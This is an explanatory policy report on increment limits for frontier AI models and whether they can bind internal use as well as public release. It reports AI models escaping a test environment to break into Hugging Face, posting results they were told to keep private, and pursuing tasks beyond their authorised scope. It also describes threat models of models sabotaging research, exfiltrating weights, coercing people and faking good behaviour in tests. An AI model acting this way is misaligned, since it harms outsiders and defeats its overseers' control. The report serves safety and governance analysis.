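# Whether increment limits on AI models can bind internal development as well as public release

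## Increment limits and the stages of a model's life

An increment limit is a rule that caps how much more capable a new artificial intelligence (AI) model may be than its predecessor, sets a minimum time between models, or does both. The idea is part of a debate, much more prominent since the summer of 2026, about how to slow the development of the most capable models without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, proposes that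 developers agree on a measured level of progress and commit not to pass it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a stated milestone.

Every increment limit needs a trigger, the act to which it applies. The trigger could be starting a training run, using a model inside the company that built it, or releasing the model, which means making it available to anyone outside that company. Suppose a law applies to release and lets a company release one new model every six months, each only slightly better than the last. A company releases a model in January and by April has trained a far better one. The law forbids the company to release that model in July because the gain is too large, so the company uses it in-house to write code and run experiments for its next model. The company has obeyed the law. Can legislators write an increment limit that also covers the model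 it kept?

Companies already hold back strong models for other reasons. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model pursued tasks outside its authorised scope, but kept it as a line of research. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, which relays Axios's reporting from unnamed sources. The internal-public gap is the difference, in capability or in time, between a developer's best in-house model and its best released one.

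### A cap on the gain and a minimum interval

Let s be a model's score on an agreed measure and t its date. A cap requires s(new) − s(old) to be at most d, and a minimum interval requires t(new) − t(old) to be at least T. Neither rule limits the pace by itself. Under a cap alone, a company could take ten permitted steps in ten weeks, and under an interval alone, it could wait six months and then take an enormous step. Together they limit the average pace to d/T. With a cap of 5 points and an interval of six months, the score can rise by about 10 points a year. The formulas do not specify which models count as "old" and "new", and a rule that counts only released models leaves out in-house models.

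An increment limit is meant to make each step small enough and long enough for people to find and correct faults before the next one. Small steps help because tests and safeguards designed for one model are more likely to suit a slightly better one, and because a fault in a slightly better model should do only slightly more damage. Time helps because people often discover faults by using a model. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei described current models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent the time on alignment, which means making a model's behaviour accord with human values.

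The argument also assumes that a small step on the chosen measure is a small step in what the model can do. Two measures recur in the debate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers held out of training:

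L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual token after reading the ones before it. A lower value means better prediction. On its internal codebase, OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 47% across the three models. This modest increase accompanied a change from fluent conversation to new mathematics.

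OpenAI adds that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level. It also expects smaller reductions in log-perplexity to accompany larger leaps in ability as log-perplexity nears its unknown floor. A fixed cap on log-perplexity reductions would therefore permit larger leaps in ability over the years. This objection applies more to log-perplexity as a measure than to increment limits in general, but anyone who drafts a cap has to address it.

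### From small experiments to general release

A model passes through roughly seven stages, though developers often overlap or repeat them. The table gives the usual position at each.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Who outside can see it | What a limit here would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | The research team | Nobody | Work on better training methods |
| Pretraining | Almost nobody, since the model is unfinished | Nobody, as a rule | The making of a stronger base model |
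| Post-training | The engineers who train it | Nobody, as a rule | Further gains from a base model that already exists |
| Internal testing | Test teams and any outside testers the company invites | The invited testers | The model's progress to later stages, if it fails |
| Internal deployment | Employees, and other AI systems in the company | Nobody, unless the company reports it or admits evaluators | The model's use in the company's own work, including research |
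| Limited release | Outsiders whom the company selects | Those outsiders | Use by selected customers and partners |
| General release | Any customer | Everyone | Use by the public |

Work on a new model begins with small experiments, in which engineers try a change to the training method on a small model and keep it if it helps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, into engineering (writing code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research. Small experiments belong mostly to research. A limit on them would restrict one source of later gains, but it would be awkward to draft because a short run on a few chips looks much like any other computing.

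In pretraining, the large first stage of training proper, the developer builds a very large computer and uses it to train a model to predict an enormous body of unstructured data. Only a limit at or before this point keeps a stronger base model from existing. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, explains why this matters for security. If a company withdraws a model from the public, outsiders can no longer misuse it through the company's service. If the company also stops using the model internally, the risks of internal use end too. But once training has produced the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, a thief can steal them from storage even if nobody runs the model again.

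Post-training covers the later stages that shape what the model can do. These include fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The gains can be large. OpenAI concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, drastically increases capability without lowering log-perplexity, so a limit on log-perplexity alone would miss that improvement. Post-training also makes it harder to decide what counts as one model. Xataka notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and the development of AI models. A rule could count the two as one step or two, depending on how it is drafted.

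Internal testing can cause harm even though its purpose is to find faults. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that versions of its models without the usual guardrails, including one not yet released, had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, as Transformer reports in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. A sensible limit would not forbid testing, but it can require secure conditions and make further progress depend on the results. Timing also matters, because a developer that tests only before release may already have used the model internally for months. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

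Internal deployment is the use of a finished or nearly finished model inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before release. The paper lists several ways an internal model may differ from its public version. Developers can use a model before they add safeguards, and they are under pressure to keep internal safeguards weak because safeguards often reduce capability. Researchers also work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model may have access to the company's computers, code and training data, and perhaps permission to change the code that trains its successor. Stix and colleagues call much of this speculative because companies disclose so little, and they criticize that lack of disclosure.

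Limited release, which gives only selected outsiders access to a model, became common for the strongest models in 2026. Google at first confined Gemini 4 Argon to chosen cybersecurity workers, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations. This report counts limited release as release, and a law could do the same. If a law instead defined release as availability to the general public, a company could sell a model far above the cap to approved customers. Independent checks of Argon are also scarce because so few people have access, according to Xataka.

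At general release, any customer can use the model and anyone can measure it. Inference means running a trained model to get answers or work from it, and external inference, which serves outside customers, brings in revenue. METR compares testing before general release to crash-testing a car, and such testing suits the dangers that come from malicious customers or mass use. METR considers it necessary but insufficient, because theft, misuse by employees and misbehaviour by the model can all occur earlier.

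### Why the in-house stages matter

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to design, train and test further AI systems. It turns internal deployment from a period of waiting into a productive stage, because a model can work on its successor and may bring that successor forward. Companies have a strong incentive to use models this way. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, and that a company able to replace hundreds of them with the equivalent of tens of millions could speed up its progress dramatically. Such a company might gain more by using its best model privately than by selling access to it.

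Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI models build better AI models, which then do the same faster. It is "full" when no human takes part. Writers use the term differently, which causes confusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* uses it only for improvement without human intervention. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reproduces a passage from September in which Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was already starting across the industry. He clearly meant a process in which people still take part.

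The companies also differ on how much AI's role in building new models explains the recent acceleration. Amodei said AI's growing ability to build the next generation was the primary cause. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its own log-perplexity in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Both statements could be true, because Amodei was speaking of the whole industry and OpenAI of one measure at one company. Still, it is not settled that AI already drives most of the progress.

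Even partial automation affects whether an increment limit serves its purpose. Transformer observes that in-house models increasingly shape and monitor their successors. A sufficiently capable one could alter results, hide inconvenient findings or steer researchers towards dead ends. A fault might then pass from one model to the next before anyone outside the company had used either. If a company releases a model every six months but trains a new one in-house every two, it can go through three generations between releases, and the six-month gap does not guarantee that anyone paused to correct the earlier ones.

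### Three senses of "bind"

Saying that an increment limit "binds" internal development can mean that its wording covers internal work, that it slows that work, or that outsiders can tell whether the company complies with it.

An increment limit covers internal development only if it restricts training or in-house use, since a developer bound by a limit on release alone could still train a model above the cap and use it internally. Anthropic has shown that a developer can treat these stages separately. Scripps News reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and announced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to research future ones.

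A rule can cover internal work without slowing it much. Anthropic's 14-day wait explicitly covers internal research, but the mathematician Häggström (2026) dismisses it as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. A limit that mentions only release could still slow internal work by cutting the revenue from external inference that helps pay for new computers.

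Outsiders can run benchmarks on a public model to see whether it exceeds a cap, but they cannot do that with a model in internal deployment. Outside oversight of such models was still limited in April 2026, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. They want developers to disclose what these models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it applies and who governs their use. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic planned to give these evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with them. Without such access, outsiders must rely largely on the company's word that its internal model is within the cap.

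## What a limit on public release leaves a developer free to do

Under a release-only limit, a company may train a model far above the cap and keep it in-house indefinitely. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may use some models only internally for their entire lifetime. Stix and colleagues infer that Safe Superintelligence, which plans to build only one product, a safe superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than humans), will very likely keep every earlier model to itself. A release-only limit would not affect such a company until it was ready to release its product. Legislators would then have to decide what to compare the product with, since the company would have no earlier release.

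Under a release limit, a company can still use its new model for AI research straight away. Many researchers expect companies to do this with or without a limit. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected public release. The other six gave more qualified answers. The most common reason for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a released model would speed up competitors. Many companies may therefore not want to release their best research models anyway, even without a limit that forbids it.

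A company that keeps its large model private can still make products from it by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. A PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed predicted that companies would train a large base model, hold it back, and serve customers with cheaper models distilled from it. Under a cap on public release, only the distilled model's score would count. The company could choose how much ability to pass on, and so have a model that just meets the cap ready for every permitted release date.

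A developer can also sell what an unreleased model produces. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with a Claude model that the company had not released, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood open for more than 150 years. Anyone can read the proof without access to the model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one approach under consideration is to offer access to advanced systems through business, scientific and mathematical applications instead of releasing their full capabilities. A law that treats any outside access as release would cover an application that lets customers put questions to the model, but not the sale of a finished drug design or computer program.

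Finally, the company can move computing power from customers to research. Chips serving customers can't be used for experiments, a trade-off that came up in ten of the interviews. One former researcher at a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A release limit could encourage the shift, because a model the company may not sell needs no chips to serve customers. Only a separate rule, such as a minimum share of computing power for customers, would prevent it.

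### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company's best internal model and its best released model both start at 160 on the ECI, close to the scores of the strongest models released in spring 2026. The law allows 5 points every six months, so released models gain 10 points a year, while internal models gain 15. Let r be the yearly gain of internal models, c the yearly gain that the law permits, and t the time in years. The internal-public gap is then

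G = (r − c) × t

If internal progress stopped at that moment, the company would need G/c years to release its backlog.

| Internal progress | Time elapsed | Best internal model | Best released model | Gap | Time to release the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 1 year | 175 | 170 | 5 | 6 months |
| 15 points a year | 2 years | 190 | 180 | 10 | 1 year |
| 30 points a year | 1 year | 190 | 170 | 20 | 2 years |
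| 30 points a year | 2 years | 220 | 180 | 40 | 4 years |

The lower two rows assume that in-house models double the speed of research. The public would then wait until the end of the third year for a model the company had at the end of the first, even if the company made no further progress in between. If internal progress continued at more than 10 points a year, the gap would never close. The table shows the gap just after each permitted release; just before a release, it is 5 points wider.

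The figure of 15 points comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which estimates that frontier models have improved by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before. Another Epoch AI estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024. Both describe the best released models across the whole industry, so the example assumes that one company's internal models improve at the same pace. The figure of 30 is more speculative because it assumes that the doubling takes effect on the first day and that faster research produces proportionally faster gains. Of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 11 suggested that a shortage of computing power could prevent this, and five thought a shortage of data could. A company that doubled its researchers' output without buying more chips would probably progress less than twice as fast.

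Epoch AI set the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A company with a 20-point gap between its internal and released models would therefore have the equivalent of GPT-5 in-house while its customers used the equivalent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it launched the index, Epoch also found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On that basis, 20 points would be four doublings, so if the released model could manage one-hour tasks, the internal one could manage 16-hour tasks, or two working days.

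These comparisons are rough. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals on the ECI depend on modelling assumptions, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. The essay adds that the apparent acceleration in 2024 may be partly an artefact of measurement. The index would also be difficult to write into law, because Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the step that the law in the example permits. Epoch also recalculates all scores together as new results arrive, so an old model's score can shift after a regulator has used it as the baseline. These problems don't affect the main result, that the gap grows whenever internal models improve faster than the law allows released ones to.

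### What can go wrong before release

In January 2025, METR argued against relying on tests just before release, and the same argument explains why a growing gap between internal and released models is dangerous. METR compares AI developers with laboratories that must secure dangerous pathogens long before anyone uses them in a product.

Thieves could take the model's weights and the methods needed to build a similar model. Employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, and a few people could decide in secret how to use a very powerful system. Even during training, the model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. A release cap prevents none of these harms and allows more time for them to occur. In the 30-point case above, the company would have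 to protect its best model from thieves for two years before it could lawfully sell it.

Keeping a model secret can also cause harm. METR's example is a model that can generate photorealistic images of any scene. People who do not know that such a model exists are easier to deceive because they have less reason to be suspicious of pictures. METR acknowledges that secrecy also provides some security, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they have not heard of. It therefore asks developers to publish their policies for handling dangerous capabilities, but not necessarily every detail of their models. It also wants them to forecast what a model will be able to do and to avoid building one that their safeguards cannot handle. A limit on release cannot enforce that advice because it applies only after a model has been built.

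Anthropic appears to accept the central point. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the companies' recent models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. These sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check their account, but it describes the kind of danger METR had predicted.

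AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, goes further and argues that delaying release can itself increase the danger. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from around the end of June 2026, describes a loop in which a company deploys a model internally and the model helps to build a more capable successor. If the successor can seize control from humans once released, and has goals that lead it to do so, the catastrophe happens at release. If it cannot yet seize control, the company uses it to build the next model, and the loop repeats. The essay argues that the cause of the catastrophe lies earlier than release, in the goals of the model that the company trusted to do its research.

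According to the essay, the company could in theory refuse to release the dangerous successor, but this is very unlikely to work. The model might behave well in tests to appear safe, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. Competition and the model's great usefulness would push the company to release it. It might also escape, or someone might steal it. By then, the company would have missed the best opportunity to intervene, before the earlier model took over the research.

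The essay also argues that delaying release keeps people outside the company from understanding what the latest models can do, studying them for faults, and using them for safety research or better public reasoning. It says delay concentrates power in the company and perhaps a few officials. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying release without also slowing development and internal use. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it would reverse the usual order and have companies release them before using them for research in-house.

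The essay says its author could easily change their mind. Its most dramatic steps assume that AI can fully automate AI research and that bad goals would survive from one generation to the next, neither of which the essay demonstrates. Its point about the pace of events doesn't depend on these assumptions. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's AI systems will be safe. A gap between releases does not guarantee that time.

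The essay warns that delays in general can end in a sudden jump, with a much stronger model released all at once. An increment limit forbids such a release, so as long as the law holds, the public receives the backlog in steps of 5 points. But legislators could repeal the law in an emergency, a thief could publish the weights, or a foreign developer could release something comparable. In the 30-point example, society might then have to absorb in a day what the law was meant to spread over two years. A larger gap also makes repeal more tempting.

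### The case for limiting release alone

Much of the best case for release-only limits comes from people who consider them insufficient. METR, for instance, accepts that testing models before release can prevent cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. A cap on release works similarly, by denying criminals access to the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that once models are capable enough to pose a risk of catastrophic misuse, delaying their release probably reduces that risk in the near term.

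The essay even sketches a strategy in which a large gap between internal and public models is an advantage. If released models never advance the frontier, attackers work with weaker tools than the best defenders have, and defenders could find and fix security flaws before attackers get a model able to exploit them. This would require discipline and a great deal of money. According to the essay, the effect of delay on misuse is also unclear over roughly one to five years and probably harmful after that. If a strict increment limit counts limited release as release, the developer cannot give its best model to a hospital or power company to help it find weaknesses, and only the developer's own staff benefit. A drafter who wanted this advantage would need to exempt approved defenders.

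Release limits also give society time to adapt. Schools, employers and regulators would face models that improved by a predictable 10 points a year, and they could observe each model's effects before the next arrived. This helps with changes that come from the public's own use of AI, but not with changes that come from inside the companies, such as a sudden flood of AI-designed products or a shift of economic power to one developer.

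Another argument is that governments should leave research free. Jeremy Howard, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), opposed rules that try to make models themselves safe rather than govern how people use them. He feared that such rules would create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society, with effects that might be irreversible. Howard was not defending release limits, and his worry applies to them too, because a limit on release alone lets researchers build what they like but leaves the strongest models in the hands of the few companies able to build them.

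A release limit would also slow the companies behind the leader. Once a model is public, competitors can use it for their own research or train their models on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this acceleration plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, though it says the benefits are greater. For someone who fears the overall pace of AI development more than the dominance of one company, slowing competitors may be the strongest reason to favour release limits. That reason is weaker if the leader uses the unreleased model to speed up its own work by more than its competitors would have gained.

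Finally, a release limit is much easier to check than a rule on internal work. One researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that verifying compliance with a ban on self-improvement would be "a nightmare". A former frontier researcher called fixed thresholds "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A release cap is crude but reliable in the same way. However, the released model, whose score everyone can check, may be years behind the developer's most capable internal model.

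### Whether lost sales would slow internal work

Defenders of a release-only limit can reply that it restrains internal work indirectly. Developers pay for new models partly with money from customers and partly with money from investors who expect more customers. If a company cannot sell its best model, it earns less, raises less, and buys fewer chips for the next one.

There is good evidence that developers face pressure to release models publicly. Financial need was the most common reason that participants gave Field and colleagues for expecting public release, and it came up in ten interviews. A startup founder argued that people overestimate how likely companies are to keep models secret, because companies must raise perhaps another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. A researcher at a frontier company said that AI companies know far less about other fields than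 about AI, so they gain a lot by selling to people who know those fields well. Anthropic told Mills that it might hold models back "even when it costs us", which implies that doing so is expensive.

A limit on public release might also slow internal development by reducing competitive pressure. In June 2026, while the US government was delaying the release of several models, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that the industry was a treadmill on which developers constantly leapfrog one another, and that this pressure had helped to drive AI's rapid progress (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). If no company can answer a competitor's release with a much better model of its own, each has less reason to hurry. But Levie was describing a race to release models, and companies competing to automate AI research would have as much reason to hurry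 as before.

The indirect effect should be strongest for a company that has no other large source of income, has customers who pay mainly for the newest model, and needs this year's sales to fund next year's training. It should also be stronger while AI contributes little to research, because the company then has no better use for a finished model than to sell it. A limit that applied in only one country could hurt such a company badly, since customers might leave for stronger foreign models.

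But if the same cap applied to every developer, customers could not get a better model from a competitor. Companies could also maintain a healthy business under the cap in the example, which allows released models to gain 10 points a year. Epoch AI measured a slower gain of about 8 points a year before April 2024, when investors were already paying for ever larger models. Companies could sell a distilled model at each permitted step. Some would have little need to, since interview participants expected laboratories inside large technology companies to have more freedom to keep models private. Safe Superintelligence's plan depends on investors who are willing to wait for a product.

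The effect of lost sales on computing power also changes over time. In another purely illustrative case, a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for customers and 40 for research. It expects to double its total next year and keep the same proportions, giving research 80 units. A release cap then reduces customers' demand by a third, and the company moves the spare 20 units to research, which rises to 60. With less revenue, the company can afford only 150 units next year. Customers need 80 of those, so research gets 70. The cap has sped up research in the first year and slowed it in the second. If the extra research in the first year produces a model that can do much of the second year's work, the later shortage of chips may not matter much.

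The need for user feedback restrains a developer less than the need for money. A company that does not release a model learns less about how it performs in hospitals, law firms or schools, which may slow the model's improvement in those fields. The company loses much less feedback on AI research, where its own employees are expert users. Some of the lost feedback would also have revealed dangerous faults. Stix and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to make released models safe and reliable, because their customers and reputations depend on it, but weaker incentives to do the same for internal models.

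Field and colleagues interviewed only 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, and roughly as many mentioned the need for revenue as mentioned the value of keeping scarce chips for research. The interviews therefore don't settle which pressure would be stronger. If Stix and colleagues are right that private use may come to be worth more than sales, a limit on release would stop indirectly restraining internal development just when internal models became most useful for building their successors.

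Lost revenue would also have to slow internal progress substantially to matter. In the first calculation above, it would have to cut internal progress by one-third, from 15 points a year to 10, just to stop the gap between internal and public models from growing. If in-house models had doubled the speed of research, the necessary cut would be two-thirds.

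## How far unreleased models run ahead, and how much they speed up AI research

The internal-public gap in the earlier calculation came from a hypothetical law. Developers already have such a gap without one, and its size depends on how long they hold each model back and how fast their models improve. If m is the delay in months and r is the yearly gain on an index, the gap is

G = r × m / 12

If models improve by 15 points a year, a four-month release delay puts a company's staff 5 points ahead of its customers. If automating AI research doubled that pace, the same delay would put them 10 points ahead. The capability gap can therefore grow even if release delays don't get longer.

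### Delays from GPT-4 to o3

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. The delay for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier, but the company had released two versions, in June and October 2024, and he did not make clear which he meant. The delay was two to five months if he meant the first version, or six to nine if he meant the second.

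OpenAI's reasoning models give shorter intervals. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024 and released it on 5 December, then previewed o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. OpenAI must have had both models before it announced them, so these intervals of about three and four months are minimums.

The figures count from different events (the end of pretraining, training in general, a public announcement), so they cannot show a precise trend, but they give no sign that delays were growing. Unreleased models also date back to at least 2022. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions one from that year that Anthropic never released.

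### Models that developers held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that its hacking ability made it too dangerous for public release. The company gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, through a programme called Project Glasswing, as Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reports. Anthropic's own researchers had the model by March, when they answered a poll about how much it helped them. In June, Anthropic published the system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5, a successor with extra safeguards for general use. The public waited more than two months longer than the staff for a comparable model. Danger may not have been the only reason for the delay, as Big Technology asked whether the warnings were partly marketing, or a cover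 for having too few chips to serve everyone.

A two-month delay can matter a great deal if the step is large. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Mythos Preview's gain on the ECI that METR's time horizon doubled about 2.86 times in the two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. That would take the horizon from about 12 hours to 87, or more than two working weeks. METR itself measured "at least" 16 hours, but its tasks were too short to measure much more, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

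Anthropic then trained three models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. It finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. All three were still unreleased when METR reported on 5 November, more than three months after Model 2 finished training.

How far Model 2 leads depends heavily on the measure. Anthropic's August 2026 report put it only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress, on the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI, according to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Zvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not bother to give it many general skills. The test is also imperfect, since Mythos Preview outscored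 the newer Mythos 5. Still, a limit based on a general index could class a model as a small step when it is a large one in AI research.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release and kept the model for research. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation in late September. In a document of 18 November, OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI had already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November for professional use and integration into other products, so the cancellation left customers waiting about seven weeks for a new version.

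| Model | Earliest known date in-house | General release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of pretraining) | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Early 2024 (training) | June and October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | December 2024 | About 3 months or more |
| o3 | December 2024 (preview) | April 2025 | About 4 months or more |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (staff use) | June 2026 (successor, Claude Fable 5) | More than 2 months |
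| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 (end of training) | None by 5 November 2026 | More than 3 months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 (internal tests) | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 | At least 7 weeks to the successor |

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that, according to unnamed sources, OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. Exame describes these models as better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research. The claim includes no scores or dates, so it doesn't show how large the gap is.

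Outsiders can inspect some of what these models produced. According to Exame, the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an unreleased Claude helped produce. Business Today reports that an unreleased OpenAI model also helped generate proofs for hundreds of problems. The proofs are good evidence of the unreleased models' mathematical ability, but not of how far those models lead in other work or how much the mathematicians contributed.

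### The attack on Hugging Face

Models under internal test have already harmed outsiders. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report. METR investigated separately and found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in the test had joined the attack.

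Hugging Face was neither a customer nor a participant in the test. Transformer reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a plane falling on people who were not passengers during a test flight.

The same week, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had posted its benchmark results on a public website despite being told to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and returned it to internal use. Transformer notes that the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event. Until then, outsiders could not have considered the incident when judging the safety of OpenAI's internal models.

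### Code, experiments and staff surveys

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because the figure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

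Even if each line were as good as before, research would not go eight times faster, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose that a researcher spends a share c of their time on coding, that AI makes the coding eight times faster, and that the rest of the job takes as long as ever. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/8)

If coding took 40% of the researcher's time, they would work about 1.5 times as fast. Coding would need to have taken 57% of their time for their speed to double.

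This simple formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they can choose more projects that need a lot of code once it takes less effort to write, which raises the gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

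Anthropic also runs controlled tests, one of which measures how much a model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

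In both cases, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. To test judgement separately, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had erred, the result is better evidence that the models improved than that they outperform researchers.

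Surveys of staff give the highest figures. In the March poll of 130 employees on research teams, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic gains as much from AI as it would if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers this very unlikely. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. It reports an estimate of about 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, also put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI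 and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

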